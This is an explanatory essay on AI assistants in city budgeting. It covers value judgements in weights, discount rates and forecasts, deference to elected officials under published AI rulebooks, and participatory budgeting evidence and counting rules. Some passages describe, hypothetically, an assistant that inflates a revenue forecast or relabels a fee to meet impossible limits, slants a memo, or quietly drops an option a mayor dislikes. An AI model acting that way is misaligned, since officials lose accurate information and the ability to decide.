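Research can show that an extra $100 usually changes a poor household's life more than a rich one's, but not that a city should add up wellbeing across households and choose the largest total. Leaving out the weights is also a value judgement, because setting η = 0 counts every household's dollars equally. Blomquist, in *Advice on guidance peer review of draft Circular A-4 regulatory analysis*, recommends basing the main estimate on conventional market values and showing the effects on different groups next to it, so that decision makers can weigh the two. This is a good default for an assistant, which should also report the turning point. It should apply a single set of weights only if the responsible officials have adopted one.

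### An optimum needs a goal

The road repairs are the best project if the goal is to maximize benefit in dollars, and the bus service is the best if the goal is to maximize benefit weighted at η = 1.3. Each is a technical optimum, meaning the best solution for a given goal and set of limits, so the city can't identify an optimum until somebody chooses the goal.

Under UK government guidance, decision makers set the objectives, and analysts may use summary figures such as the benefit-cost ratio only to compare options that serve the same objective. An analyst therefore can't conclude from ratios of 1.8 for a flood wall and 1.5 for a library that the city should build the wall.

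Even for a single objective, the benefit-cost ratio can depend on how the analyst classifies a harm. Suppose a road project costs $2.0 million, brings $3.0 million of benefit and causes $0.5 million of noise. If the analyst adds the noise to the costs, the ratio is 3.0 / 2.5 = 1.20. If the analyst subtracts it from the benefits, the ratio is 2.5 / 2.0 = 1.25. The net benefit is $0.5 million either way, but a rival project with a ratio of 1.22 would rank above the road under the first method and below it under the second.

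Some technical numbers combine several kinds of statement. To compare benefits in different years, analysts reduce later ones by a yearly discount rate. The British rate for the first 30 years is 3.5%, at which $1 million of flood damage avoided in 30 years counts as about $356,000 today. Freeman and Groom set out how the Treasury arrived at it:

3.5% = 0.5% + (1 × 2%) + 1%

The 2% is a forecast of growth in consumption per person, and the 1 in front of it is the elasticity again. The last 1% is an allowance for catastrophe. The 0.5% is "pure time preference", a reduction in a benefit's value only because it comes later, which is a value judgement. At 0.5% a year, one hospital today is worth about as much as two identical hospitals in 140 years. Freeman and Groom recommended a rate of 3% for most projects, partly because they thought the growth forecast was out of date. At 3%, the flood protection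 would count as about $412,000. A council member can accept Freeman and Groom's forecast and reject their value judgements, or the reverse, but only if the assistant shows the parts separately.

Freeman and Groom's annexes warn officials not to act as "philosopher-kings" who choose ethical parameters and conceal the choice in a formula. They also quote the economist Lucas, who complains that discount rates built from models "effectively delegate an important part of the decision-making process to analysts". Lucas prefers market prices, which anyone can check. Market prices partly reflect who has money to spend, so using them still involves an ethical judgement, but his complaint about delegation is fair. It applies more strongly to an AI assistant, which the council can't question at a hearing or dismiss.

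### Which way a forecast should err

Forecasts seem safer for an assistant to supply than weights, because events eventually show whether a forecast was right. Many scientists and philosophers have held that values should not influence such work. *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk* (Hoyningen-Huene, 2023) describes this "value-free ideal" as letting non-scientific values influence the choice of topic but not the assessment of evidence. In budgeting, the council would choose what to forecast, but the forecaster would give the same answer whatever the council's values.

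The philosopher Richard Rudner challenged the ideal in 1953 with what philosophers now call the argument from inductive risk. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so someone has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to act on. As *Inductive Risk* summarizes the argument, that standard should depend on the practical consequences of being wrong. People reasonably want stronger evidence that a drug is safe than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

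A revenue forecast works the same way. If the example city budgets for too much revenue, it has to make sudden cuts in the middle of the year. If it budgets for too little, it cuts services or raises taxes when it didn't need to. Suppose the evidence makes every figure between $184 million and $200 million equally likely. Let *a* be the harm from each dollar of shortfall and *b* the harm from each dollar of unnecessary cuts or taxes. Raising the budgeted figure by a dollar adds harm *a* if revenue turns out lower than that figure, and avoids harm *b* if revenue turns out higher. Expected harm is smallest when the two balance, which happens when

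probability of a shortfall = *b* / (*a* + *b*).

| View of the two errors | Accepted chance of a shortfall | Revenue to budget | Gap to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shortfall is three times as bad | 25% | $188 million | $12 million |
| Both are equally bad | 50% | $192 million | $8 million |
| Unnecessary cuts are three times as bad | 75% | $196 million | $4 million |

The evidence is the same in all three rows, yet the gap in the last row is a third of the gap in the first. If the city closed the gap with a flat fee, each household would pay $300 in the cautious case and $100 in the hopeful one. Finance officers tend to have good reasons for caution, since an unexpected surplus, unlike a shortfall, can go into reserves. But caution can also lead the city to close a family's library branch over a gap that never appears.

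Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument, proposes in *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning* to replace the value-free ideal with a different one that still protects the integrity of expert reasoning. Douglas's *Values in Science* also discusses the distinction between direct and indirect roles for values. In a budget, asking for stronger evidence before counting on a new source of revenue, because a shortfall would hurt, gives values an indirect role. Lowering the forecast out of a preference for smaller government gives them a direct role. An assistant should disclose when the harm of a shortfall has led it to ask for stronger evidence, and it should never change a forecast to suit a political preference.

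It also helps to distinguish correcting a forecast from being cautious. Project planners tend to underestimate costs and overestimate benefits, and the UK government requires analysts to adjust for this "optimism bias", preferably using their own organization's past errors. If the example city's forecasts have been 2% too high on average, lowering $192 million to about $188 million corrects a known error. Lowering it by the same amount because a shortfall would be painful is a value judgement. Both adjustments give the same number, so the assistant has to record which one it made. If it made both, the figure would fall to about $184 million and the gap would double to $16 million.

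### Whether a range removes the choice

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the standard reply to Rudner in the 1950s. He argued that scientists don't need to accept or reject anything, because they can report how probable each outcome is and leave the decision to others. For a budget, the assistant would report that revenue will probably be between $184 million and $200 million, and the council would decide how much risk to take.

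This is mostly good advice. The table above follows it, and a council that sees all three rows has more control than one that sees only "$192 million". Under British guidance, analysts should similarly give a central estimate with a range, and the "switching values" at which an option would stop being worthwhile. Decision makers then consider how much risk they are willing to accept.

The reply doesn't remove every choice, however. Rudner had already answered that reporting a probability means accepting a claim about that probability. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele strengthens the argument by looking at the form in which advisers have to communicate their results, and concludes that, for practical reasons, they can't avoid value judgements. For example, an adopted budget has one revenue figure, because the law requires it to balance and a range can't balance.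 Someone has to turn the range into that figure, and an assistant filling in the spreadsheet will do so itself unless it stops to ask.

Choosing a forecast's range also takes judgement. A forecaster who uses the last ten years of receipts may leave out the last severe recession, and one who reports an 80% range leaves out the best and worst tenths of outcomes. A budget has hundreds of lines, and council members wouldn't read a range for every one, so the assistant has to decide which uncertainties to show them, based on what could go wrong and for whom.

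Freeman and Groom reject ranges for discount rates. They recommend that the Treasury publish a single rate for each level of risk and length of time, and that analysts stop testing alternatives. They argue that a present value should reflect the Treasury's single best view of social welfare. For projects that affect later generations, they want analysts to report the undiscounted benefits year by year, so that people can discuss fairness separately. Using a single published rate also prevents a department from picking the rate that makes its favorite project pass.

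Their advice is compatible with Jeffrey's if each applies to a different kind of uncertainty. A range gives the council information it needs when the uncertainty is about the world, as with next year's sales tax revenue, but a single figure can be better for uncertainty about values, provided that an accountable body chose it in public and the raw numbers remain visible. If the example city has a written policy of budgeting for revenue it has a 75% chance of reaching, the assistant should apply and cite that policy. Otherwise, it should show the range, say which figure it used as a placeholder, and ask the budget officer whose decision it is.

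### Options that lose on every aim

Some options are simply worse than others, and an assistant that sees value judgements everywhere may become useless by presenting every option as a matter of taste. An option is dominated if another is at least as good on every stated aim and better on at least one. Suppose the parks department must save the missing $300,000, and the council has said it wants to preserve swimming hours, jobs and playground inspections. Staff propose three ways to save that amount.

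| Option | Weekly swimming hours lost | Jobs lost | Yearly inspections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the east pool | 40 | 3 | 0 |
| Shorten hours at both pools | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| Inspect playgrounds less often | 0 | 1 | 60 |

Closing the east pool loses more swimming hours and more jobs than shortening hours at both pools, and it saves no more inspections. It is the worse of the two however the three aims are ranked, and the assistant should say so plainly. The assistant can't say which of the two remaining options is worse, because shorter hours preserve inspections while fewer inspections preserve swimming hours and a job, and somebody has to decide how much each of those is worth.

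The same reasoning applies to distributional weights. If two projects cost the same and one brings more benefit to both richer and poorer households, it ranks higher at every value of η, so the council doesn't need to debate elasticities. Jacksonville was looking for savings of this sort when it searched for vendors that charged different prices for similar work. If the work is identical, paying the higher price serves no aim the city has stated.

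This conclusion holds only for the stated aims. The more expensive vendor might employ local apprentices, or closing the east pool might avoid a $2 million repair. The assistant should therefore name the aims it compared and ask whether any are missing. If the budget officer adds the repair bill, closing the pool may no longer be dominated, and the council will have a real choice about whether to close it.

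## Taking priorities from elected officials

Before it writes a draft, the assistant should find out who decides whether the example city closes its east pool, and what they have already decided. The decision-maker changes during the year. While the mayor is preparing a proposal, the mayor's priorities govern it, within the law and the council's adopted policies. Once the proposal reaches the council, members can rewrite it. The person using the assistant is usually a budget analyst. The analyst is a principal, meaning a person or body whose instructions the assistant is working under, but has no more right than the assistant to choose between swimming hours and playground inspections.

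OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's rules for model behavior, argues that even a very capable model cannot work out the right priorities by itself. Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in a subject like math, where everyone agrees on what counts as success, but it "does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" about values. Key made much the same point about economics in 1940. OpenAI adds that if it trained models to obey only the instructions that fit its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality for everyone who uses them. In budgeting, a software company would be deciding how much a town should value its library.

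OpenAI also has a commercial reason to take this view, since governments are more likely to buy a tool that does what they ask. The argument doesn't depend on that motive, though. Even a much smarter model, which would forecast revenue better, would have no mandate from voters to set budget priorities.

### Reading, asking and assuming

The simplest way to learn officials' priorities is to read what they have adopted, such as the council's policies on reserves and fees, its recent resolutions and the mayor's instructions to departments. A campaign speech isn't adopted policy. It is also easy to read too much into the adopted documents. For example, "public safety is our top priority" doesn't settle whether the police should be exempt from a 4% cut.

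The files an analyst uploads also contain other people's wishes. The parks department's request, for example, might say "Pool hours are protected." Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for its models, text in attachments, quotations and web pages has no authority unless someone with authority delegates it. OpenAI wrote this rule largely to stop hidden malicious instructions, but it also suits budgeting. The sentence about pool hours is good evidence of what the parks department wants, but only the mayor or council can make it a limit on the draft.

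If the documents leave a choice open, the assistant should ask about it, but only when the answer would change the draft. When the budget officer asks it to close the $8 million gap, the two most important questions are how much new revenue officials will accept and whether they will exempt any departments from cuts.

| New revenue officials accept | Cut if all departments share it | Cut to the rest if half the fund is exempt |
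|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 8% |
| A $100 fee per household ($4 million) | 2% | 4% |
| $8 million from fees or taxes | 0% | 0% |

Depending on officials' answers, the parks budget could be cut by as much as 8% or not at all. The assistant should ask about revenue first, because if officials accept the full $8 million, it no longer needs to ask about exemptions. It shouldn't ask whether to round to the nearest thousand dollars. OpenAI tells its models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and to replace trivial questions with stated assumptions that the user can correct.

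If the draft is due and nobody is available to answer, the assistant can proceed and add a note: "This draft assumes no new taxes or fees and cuts every department by 4%. No adopted policy requires either. A $100 household fee would halve the cut." The note belongs near the top of the draft itself, because people paste drafts into emails without the conversation.

Stating an assumption is less safe than getting an answer, though, because a first draft easily becomes the starting point for bargaining. By the time a council member reads that the 4% cut was only an assumption, departments may have spent a month planning for it. If an assistant can't get an answer to one of the two large questions, it should probably prepare two drafts. Palm Coast's council asked its staff for two budgets at different tax rates, so some officials are already familiar with this format.

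### OpenAI's rules on whose instructions count

The 2025 *Model Spec* gives every instruction a level of authority, and when two instructions conflict, the model follows the one with more authority. OpenAI calls this the chain of command.

| Level | Who sets it | Example in budget work |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI; nobody can override it | Don't target one group's political views for manipulation |
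| System | OpenAI | Comply with applicable law |
| Developer | Whoever builds the application | A vendor limits the tool to budget questions |
| User | The person typing | An analyst asks for a memo |
| Guideline | OpenAI; context alone can override it | State assumptions or ask when a request is unclear |

The chain ranks people by their role in the software, which is a poor guide to their public authority. A mayor and a summer intern using the same tool are both users, and both rank below whoever wrote the tool's standing instructions, which may be a vendor or the city's technology department. An assistant could follow the chain and still adopt a contested priority from someone who had no right to set it.

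In one of OpenAI's own examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as someone who opposes affirmative action, and a user then asks whether it believes in affirmative action. OpenAI treats a one-sided "No" as the correct response, while acknowledging that the user may not know about the developer's instruction. If a mayor's office set up the assistant that council members use and told it to answer as an opponent of property taxes, members could mistake advocacy for analysis. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to compromise objectivity in its own products such as ChatGPT. It encourages, but does not require, outside developers and organizations that run their own ChatGPT subscriptions to follow similar principles. A city can reduce the risk by publishing its assistant's standing instructions and letting the council write its own.

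The rulebook's section "Don't have an agenda" applies more easily to budgeting. In it, OpenAI forbids its models from steering users toward the models' own goals. It counts concealing relevant facts, selectively emphasizing some views, and refusing to discuss a controversial topic as steering. A model that left property taxes off a list of ways to close the gap because it disliked them would break this rule, even if every figure on the list were correct.

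Objectivity is a default that users and developers can override, but only explicitly. If the budget officer complains about taxes for three messages and then asks for the options, the assistant should still present all three fairly, because the complaints aren't an instruction to argue against taxes. If the officer writes "make the case against a tax increase", the assistant can do that. OpenAI sensibly explains that an explicit instruction keeps the change of stance visible. A finance director who reviews the conversation later can find the sentence that asked for advocacy.

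OpenAI's sample answer to the question "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" illustrates the default. Its opening paragraph says that higher taxes can raise revenue for public services and that supporters consider them fair. It then gives opponents' arguments that higher taxes may discourage investment and drive wealthy people to move. It ends by saying that tax rates involve balancing revenue, economic effects, and values about fairness and efficiency.

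This is a reasonable answer to a stranger with a general question, but it would be little use to a budget officer, because it contains no figures and the officer already knows that people disagree. In the example city, the assistant could write that the property tax increase would cost the owner of a home with a taxable value of $100,000 about $80 a year and the owner of a $500,000 home about $400, while the flat fee would cost each owner $200. It could add that the choice depends partly on whether households should pay equally or in proportion to the value of their homes. This answer is just as neutral and leaves the council with a much narrower question to decide.

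OpenAI also expects its models to argue one side on request. If a user asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three stories, the model should write it, and refusing on the grounds that such limits cause sprawl is a violation. The root rule on manipulation allows a persuasive speech for a broad audience, but not a message that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or demographic group. A model could write a mayor a speech in favor of the household fee, but not a letter designed to frighten elderly homeowners about the alternative.

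OpenAI replaced this version on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The parts most relevant to budgets seem to remain. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults. Users can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer one from what it thinks they want to hear.

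Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. Budgets involve many difficult cases, so a city shouldn't expect the rulebook to settle them.

It also should not assume that models follow the rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version. When OpenAI tested its models against an earlier version, overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These averages cover every kind of behavior in the rules, so results on budget work could be much better or worse.

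### Rules from Microsoft and Anthropic

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a report in THE Journal, the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

This rule would help with impossible instructions, which are common in budgeting. Suppose the example city's council forbids new taxes and fees and also limits cuts to 3%. The largest permitted cut saves $6 million, leaving $2 million of the gap. An assistant trying to balance the budget anyway could rename a fee as a "service charge" or inflate the revenue forecast. It should instead report that no draft can satisfy both limits and the balanced-budget law, and ask which limit the council wants to relax.

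Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces a long description of the values and behavior the company wants from its Claude models, and its reasons for wanting them. It concedes that Claude's outputs might not always match the description. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Good character may be a better guide in situations nobody foresaw, but a finance officer can more easily test a rule like "stay objective unless someone explicitly asks for a side", because it is fairly clear when a model has broken it.

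"Human control" and "faithfulness to human intent" are both good principles for an assistant, but neither specifies who should prevail when a mayor and a council want different budgets, a problem governments have more experience with than AI companies do.

### Neutral competence

Budget offices have long employed experts to serve politicians they may not have voted for. In *OMB and the Presidency* (1975), the political scientist Hugh Heclo described the ideal as "neutral competence". Career staff in the White House budget office were supposed to give their cooperation and best independent judgement to the leaders of whichever party held office. In his view, being neutral meant staying uncommitted enough to serve the next president as well, and it gave staff no special insight into the public interest. He worried that the office was losing this neutrality as it became more closely identified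 with the president's own politics.

Britain's Civil Service Code sets out a similar arrangement. Officials must present the facts and options accurately, including inconvenient facts, but once ministers have decided, officials must not frustrate the decision. The senior official responsible for a department's spending can also ask the minister for a written direction to go ahead with a proposal the official thinks is poor value. If the minister gives the direction, the policy proceeds and the minister takes public responsibility for it.

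Suppose the mayor wants to close the east pool, although shortening hours at both pools would serve the council's stated aims better. The assistant should say so plainly and ask whether the mayor has another aim. If the mayor still wants the closure, the assistant should draft it competently and keep the comparison in the supporting material. It should not bury the closure in an appendix or write a deliberately weak justification, since either would undermine the mayor's decision.

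The mayor has authority over priorities, such as how much low taxes matter compared with swimming hours, but not over facts, law or disclosure. The mayor can choose a cautious or hopeful revenue forecast within the range the evidence supports, but can't choose $205 million if that range ends at $200 million. The mayor also can't treat a union contract as optional, or have staff tell the council that no alternatives exist when they have prepared three.

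The comparison with civil servants has limits. A budget analyst can resign or explain a disagreement to the council in person, and has usually learned from colleagues which instructions are improper. The assistant has access only to the conversation and its files, and it may help both the mayor and the mayor's main opponent on the same day. It therefore depends more on written rules about who is asking and for what purpose.

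### Four requests about the same gap

Suppose the mayor has chosen the 4% across-the-board cut. The parks department would get $10.08 million, which is 0.8% more than last year but 4% less than the cost of maintaining current services. Four people ask the assistant for help.

If the mayor wants a speech, the assistant can argue that household bills are rising and the city should cut back too, and can mention that parks would get $80,000 more than last year. It can't write that services will be unaffected or that the law requires cuts. It should also tell the mayor, outside the speech, that critics will accurately call this a 4% cut. The mayor can decide whether the speech responds to them. The speech can be one-sided without misleading anyone about what it is, because the audience knows it is listening to a politician.

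A budget analyst wants a staff memo for the council that compares the cut, the fee and the property tax. Its readers expect a fair comparison, so the memo should give both parks figures and treat the three options in similar depth. The memo can be one-sided even if every statement in it is true, for example by calling the fee a "burden" and the cut a "saving", or by giving a page to the tax's drawbacks and a line to the cut's.

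Suppose someone in the mayor's office tells the analyst to make the cut look as good as possible. OpenAI's 2025 rules might not prevent a slanted memo, because objectivity and honesty toward third parties are defaults that an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI warns that using its models to mislead people may violate its usage policies, but the company would enforce those policies only after the fact. A public budget needs a stricter rule. The assistant can write the case for the cut under the mayor's name, or a memo that openly recommends the cut and lists the alternatives, but it shouldn't label either one a neutral comparison.

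An opposition council member wants an amendment that would replace half of the cut with a property tax increase. A $0.40 increase raises $4 million and a 2% cut saves $4 million, so the amendment balances. The assistant should check the amendment as carefully as it checked the mayor's plan, and it can write a speech attacking the mayor's plan. The speech can say that parks would lose 4% of what the current service costs, but not that they would get less money than last year. If both politicians use the same city system, the assistant should not show the member's questions to the mayor's office or the mayor's unreleased drafts to the member. Otherwise one side, probably the one that doesn't control the system, will stop using it.

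A residents' group that wants a letter to save the east pool can decide what the letter says and how passionately it argues, though it has no authority over the city's draft. The assistant should mention that the parks department would have to find the saving elsewhere, in case the group wants to suggest where. The assistant can't invent signatures or claim a drowning that never happened. OpenAI notes in the 2025 rulebook that its usage policies prohibit campaigning and lobbying, including political messaging at scale. It isn't obvious that one letter to a council counts as lobbying, but 500 versions disguised as the work of 500 different residents would be hard to defend. If a city analyst later uploads the letter for a summary, the assistant should treat its demands as information about what residents want, just like the parks department's sentence about pool hours.

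### When the mayor and the council disagree

Suppose the council passed a resolution in March against closing any library branch, and in May the mayor tells the budget office to draft a closure. Mayors can usually propose things a council has said it opposes, so the assistant can write the draft. It should tell the mayor's office about the resolution and note in the proposal that the closure departs from it. If the council then rejects the closure and adopts a budget that funds the branch, that decision overrides the mayor's preference. A later request to withhold the branch's money without legal authority would raise the question of when the assistant should refuse to obey, rather than whose priorities it should follow.

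Job titles don't reliably show who has authority. Jacksonville's mayor controls the budget proposal, while Palm Coast's has one of five council votes. An assistant should read the city's charter or ask, because if it assumed every mayor was a chief executive, it would treat one council member's wishes as city policy in places like Palm Coast.

Even an assistant that defers to the right officials at each stage could shift power from the council to the mayor. The mayor's office has the data, the staff and several months to prepare. In Jacksonville the council has about eleven weeks to review the proposal. If the mayor's staff can use AI to test a hundred versions of a budget and write a rebuttal to every likely amendment, part-time council members may find it even harder to challenge the mayor's proposal. Deferring to the mayor during the proposal stage would then give the mayor a far larger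 advantage than the charter was meant to give.

The opposite could also happen, because a council member with no staff may gain more from a cheap, competent AI analyst than a mayor who already employs twenty analysts. There seems to be no good evidence yet on which effect is larger, and it probably depends on who gets the tool and the data first.

Congress faced a version of this problem before AI, and created the CBO in 1974 partly so that it would no longer depend on the president's budget office for figures. Jacksonville's council also has its own auditor. A city that gives its executive an AI assistant should give the council equivalent access, as well as the spreadsheets behind the proposal, not just the printed tables. The assistant can help by leaving its formulas and assumptions in a form that a council member's own assistant can rerun. Decisions about access are beyond the assistant's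 control, but the council can make them because it votes on the money that pays for the tool.

### People whom officials don't represent

Elected officials don't speak for everyone. Many residents don't vote, and children and noncitizens generally can't. People who will move to the city in ten years will help repay debts they had no say in. A council may neglect a poor neighborhood for decades and still win every election. An assistant that follows that council's priorities will help it neglect the neighborhood more efficiently.

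This objection is serious, and deference doesn't fully answer it. But an assistant that tried to correct the council would have to guess what the missing people want and how much their wishes should count. It would have no mandate for either guess, whereas voters can at least remove a bad council. If many cities used the same model, the same guess would influence all of their budgets.

Within its role, the assistant can still tell the council that a closure affects a neighborhood where few people came to the hearing, or that borrowing moves part of the cost to future residents. It can also suggest finding out what residents want, perhaps through a vote on part of the budget. If officials ignore this information, their opponents can use it against them.

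### Deference and flattery

An assistant that adopts a mayor's priorities may also start accepting the mayor's factual claims. If the mayor writes, "A 4% cut won't really affect services, right?", the easiest reply is a reassuring one. OpenAI instructs its models not to change the facts in an answer to suit how a question is asked, and to act as "a firm sounding board" rather than a source of praise. A mayor who favors cuts and one who favors taxes should therefore get the same estimate of lost swimming hours, even though the assistant would help them write different budgets.

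Flattery is harder to detect when an assistant acts on what it expects the user to want. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the October 2026 rules warn against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model can raise consequences the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has made. If the assistant expects the mayor to accept a household fee once the cuts become unpopular, it can point out the likely reaction to the cuts, but it can't add the fee to the draft on that basis.

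The same revision gives models more guidance on using memories and past conversations to understand what people want, which makes this discipline harder to keep. After two budget seasons, an assistant with a memory will know that the mayor hates property taxes. It can use that knowledge to put the version without a tax increase first and expect hard questions about the other one. If it stops including the tax option because the mayor always rejects it, the mayor may never notice that the option is missing, and loses the chance to change course in a year when the alternative is closing a fire station.

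## Using participatory budgeting to learn what residents want

Officials can learn what residents would choose through participatory budgeting, in which residents propose projects, such as a playground or a safer crossing, and vote on which ones to fund with part of the city's budget. Officials learn more from this vote than from a list of wishes, because voters know the city can't afford every project. An AI assistant still has choices to make, because the same ballots can produce different winners under different counting rules, and language models can now supply votes that no resident cast.

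### From assemblies in Porto Alegre to online votes

Porto Alegre, a Brazilian city of about 1.2 million people, began participatory budgeting in 1989, four years after military rule ended and just after the left-wing Workers' Party won the mayor's office. *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality* (Gonçalves, 2014) describes a yearly cycle that starts with neighborhood assemblies open to all residents. Officials report on the public works approved in earlier years, and residents discuss what their area needs, list the investments they want and elect representatives.

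The representatives then rank the neighborhoods' demands. A council of residents' representatives and officials combines this ranking with weights for the share of the population a project would serve, how poor the area is and how badly it lacks the service. The city's legislature still has to approve the budget, and the mayor is not legally required to build everything in it. But the residents' representatives monitor the projects and report delays, which makes broken promises easier to notice.

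Most programs now rely less on meetings and more on ballots. In the usual form, which Yang, Hausladen and colleagues describe in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023), residents submit proposals, often online, and then vote, and the city funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024) reports more than 11,000 cases worldwide and annual investment of around €137 million through these programs in Poland.

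The money that residents allocate through participatory budgeting usually comes from the budget for new investment, such as clinics and street paving. The process is therefore a poor tool for closing the example city's $8 million gap. The council can learn from it which new crossing residents want most, but not whether they would give up a library branch to avoid a household fee.

### What changed in Brazil

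Brazil has the best evidence on whether participatory budgeting changes anything, because hundreds of its cities adopted it at different times and some later dropped it. Gonçalves followed 3,650 areas from 1990 to 2004, of which 228 used participatory budgeting at some point. Gonçalves compared changes in spending and infant deaths in areas with and without the program, controlling for nationwide changes, state trends, the mayor's party and budget size.

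Areas that adopted the program were richer and more urban to begin with, so Gonçalves repeated the analysis on narrower groups.

| Areas compared | Rise in health and sanitation's share of the budget | Fall in infant deaths per 1,000 infants |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,650 areas | 3.3 percentage points | About 2 |
| Adopters and non-adopters with similar incomes | 2.0 points | About 1 |
| Adopters only, before and after | 1.2 points | About 1 |

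Health and sanitation took up about 11% of the average budget in 1990, so even the smallest estimate is a noticeable shift. The shift also matches what residents asked for, since assemblies regularly ranked sewers, drainage and paving near the top. Total spending per person did not rise. In the full comparison, the money came from education, housing and administration, so residents who cared most about schools may not have welcomed the change.

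The evidence on infant deaths is weaker. In the two narrower comparisons, the estimates are statistically significant only at the 10% level, which is a loose standard. Infant mortality across Brazil fell from 48 to 33 per 1,000 births between 1991 and 2000, so participatory budgeting could explain only a small part of the improvement. None of these comparisons can rule out that mayors who introduced it may have made other health reforms at the same time.

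Touchton and Wampler (2014), in *Improving Social Well-Being Through New Democratic Institutions*, studied the 253 Brazilian cities with at least 100,000 residents from 1989 to 2008. They matched observations of cities with and without participatory budgeting by size, wealth, politics and region. Adoption was associated with 6% more spending on health and sanitation, 8% more civil society organizations and 11% lower infant mortality. The differences were larger where programs had lasted longer. Cities with at least eight years of participatory budgeting spent 23% more on health and sanitation than cities without it, while cities with less than four years showed no statistically significant increase.

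The mayor's party mattered too. Touchton and Wampler estimate 23 infant deaths per 1,000 births in cities with both a Workers' Party mayor and participatory budgeting, 26 with the program alone, 27 with the mayor alone and 29 with neither.

Touchton and Wampler's finding about long-running programs may partly reflect which programs survive. *Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil?* finds that cities were more likely to keep the program if they had larger budgets per person, more money for investment and the same political leadership. *Political effects on the discontinuation of participatory budgeting in municipalities* also links abandoning the program to a change of local government. Touchton and Wampler control for budgets and the mayor's party, but a stable, well-run city could both keep its program and reduce infant deaths for reasons these variables don't capture.

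An earlier study of Brazil's 220 largest cities, *Voice, Votes, and Resources* (Boulding and Wampler, 2010), found that cities with participatory budgeting spent a slightly larger share of their budgets on health and education, but it found little evidence of better outcomes. Its data ended in 2000, so the benefits may have taken longer to appear. A later review, *Participatory budgeting and well-being* (Touchton, McNulty and Wampler, 2024), still found very few rigorous large comparisons anywhere and argued that results depend on a program's rules and on local conditions.

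Participatory budgeting probably moved Brazilian spending toward what participants wanted, and it may have saved some infants' lives, but an American city shouldn't expect the same benefits from an online poll. At the start of the 1990s, fewer than 20% of Brazilian households were connected to the public sewer network, so there was a great deal to gain from listening to people without a connection. Brazilian participants also met officials in person and checked the public works afterward, which residents don't get to do if an assistant only collects and counts their votes.

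### One hundred voters and three projects

Porto Alegre's weights for poverty and need are value judgements that the city wrote into its counting rule. A simple count of votes also contains a value judgement, though a less obvious one.

Suppose the example city sets aside $100,000 for a trial, and 100 residents vote, each approving as many projects as they like. Sixty approve both project A and project B, which cost $50,000 each, and the other forty approve only project C, which costs $40,000.

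Under the usual rule, the city funds the projects with the most votes. A and B have sixty votes each and C has forty, so the city funds A and B and has no money left. Those two projects received 120 votes in total, all from the same sixty people. The other forty voters, 40% of the total, get nothing they voted for.

The Method of Equal Shares, which computer scientists proposed in 2021, divides the money among the voters before it counts anything. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) explains it as voters forming groups to "buy" projects that everyone in the group approves. No money really changes hands. In the trial, it works like this:

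1. Each of the 100 voters gets an equal share of the budget, $1,000.
2. The sixty supporters of A and B hold $60,000, enough to buy either project for about $833 each. The forty supporters of C hold exactly $40,000, enough to buy it for $1,000 each.
3. The method first buys the project that is cheapest for each supporter. A and B tie, and a tie-break picks A. Its supporters pay $833.33 each and keep $166.67.
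4. The same sixty voters now have $10,000 left between them, which is too little for B. C's supporters still have their $40,000, so the method buys C.
5. The remaining $10,000 can't buy anything and stays unspent.

| | Vote count | Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | A and B | A and C |
| Approvals satisfied | 120 | 100 |
| Voters with no project they approved | 40 | 0 |
| Money unspent | $0 | $10,000 |

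Supporters of B can fairly ask why their project lost to one with twenty fewer votes. Supporters of C can reply that 40% of the voters should decide how to spend about 40% of the money. Both sides agree on what the ballots contain but disagree about whether a public budget should satisfy as many approvals as possible or give every sizable group something, so the ballots can't settle the argument.

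Spreading the money more evenly lowers total satisfaction, but the size of the drop depends on how one measures satisfaction. Equal Shares lowers the total by about 17% (from 120 to 100) if one counts approvals, and by about 23% (from $6.0 million to $4.6 million) if one counts the dollars spent on projects each voter approved, added up over all voters.

A simple vote count also gives sponsors little reason to save money, because a project gets the same number of votes at $50,000 as at $30,000. Yang and colleagues warn that this encourages people to inflate costs and bundle small projects into large ones. Equal Shares gives sponsors more reason to control costs, because a higher price uses up more of their supporters' own shares.

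### What to do with the leftover money

The $10,000 left over in the trial is small compared with what real elections leave unspent. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024) reports that the method allocates on average only 45% of the available budget in real participatory budgeting votes, because many groups of supporters can't cover a project's price. Cities therefore need another rule for spending the rest, and this rule can also change the winner.

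Suppose C costs $45,000 instead of $40,000. Its forty supporters can no longer afford it, so Equal Shares funds only A, leaving $50,000. If the city spends that on the remaining project with the most votes, it funds B, and the forty voters get nothing.

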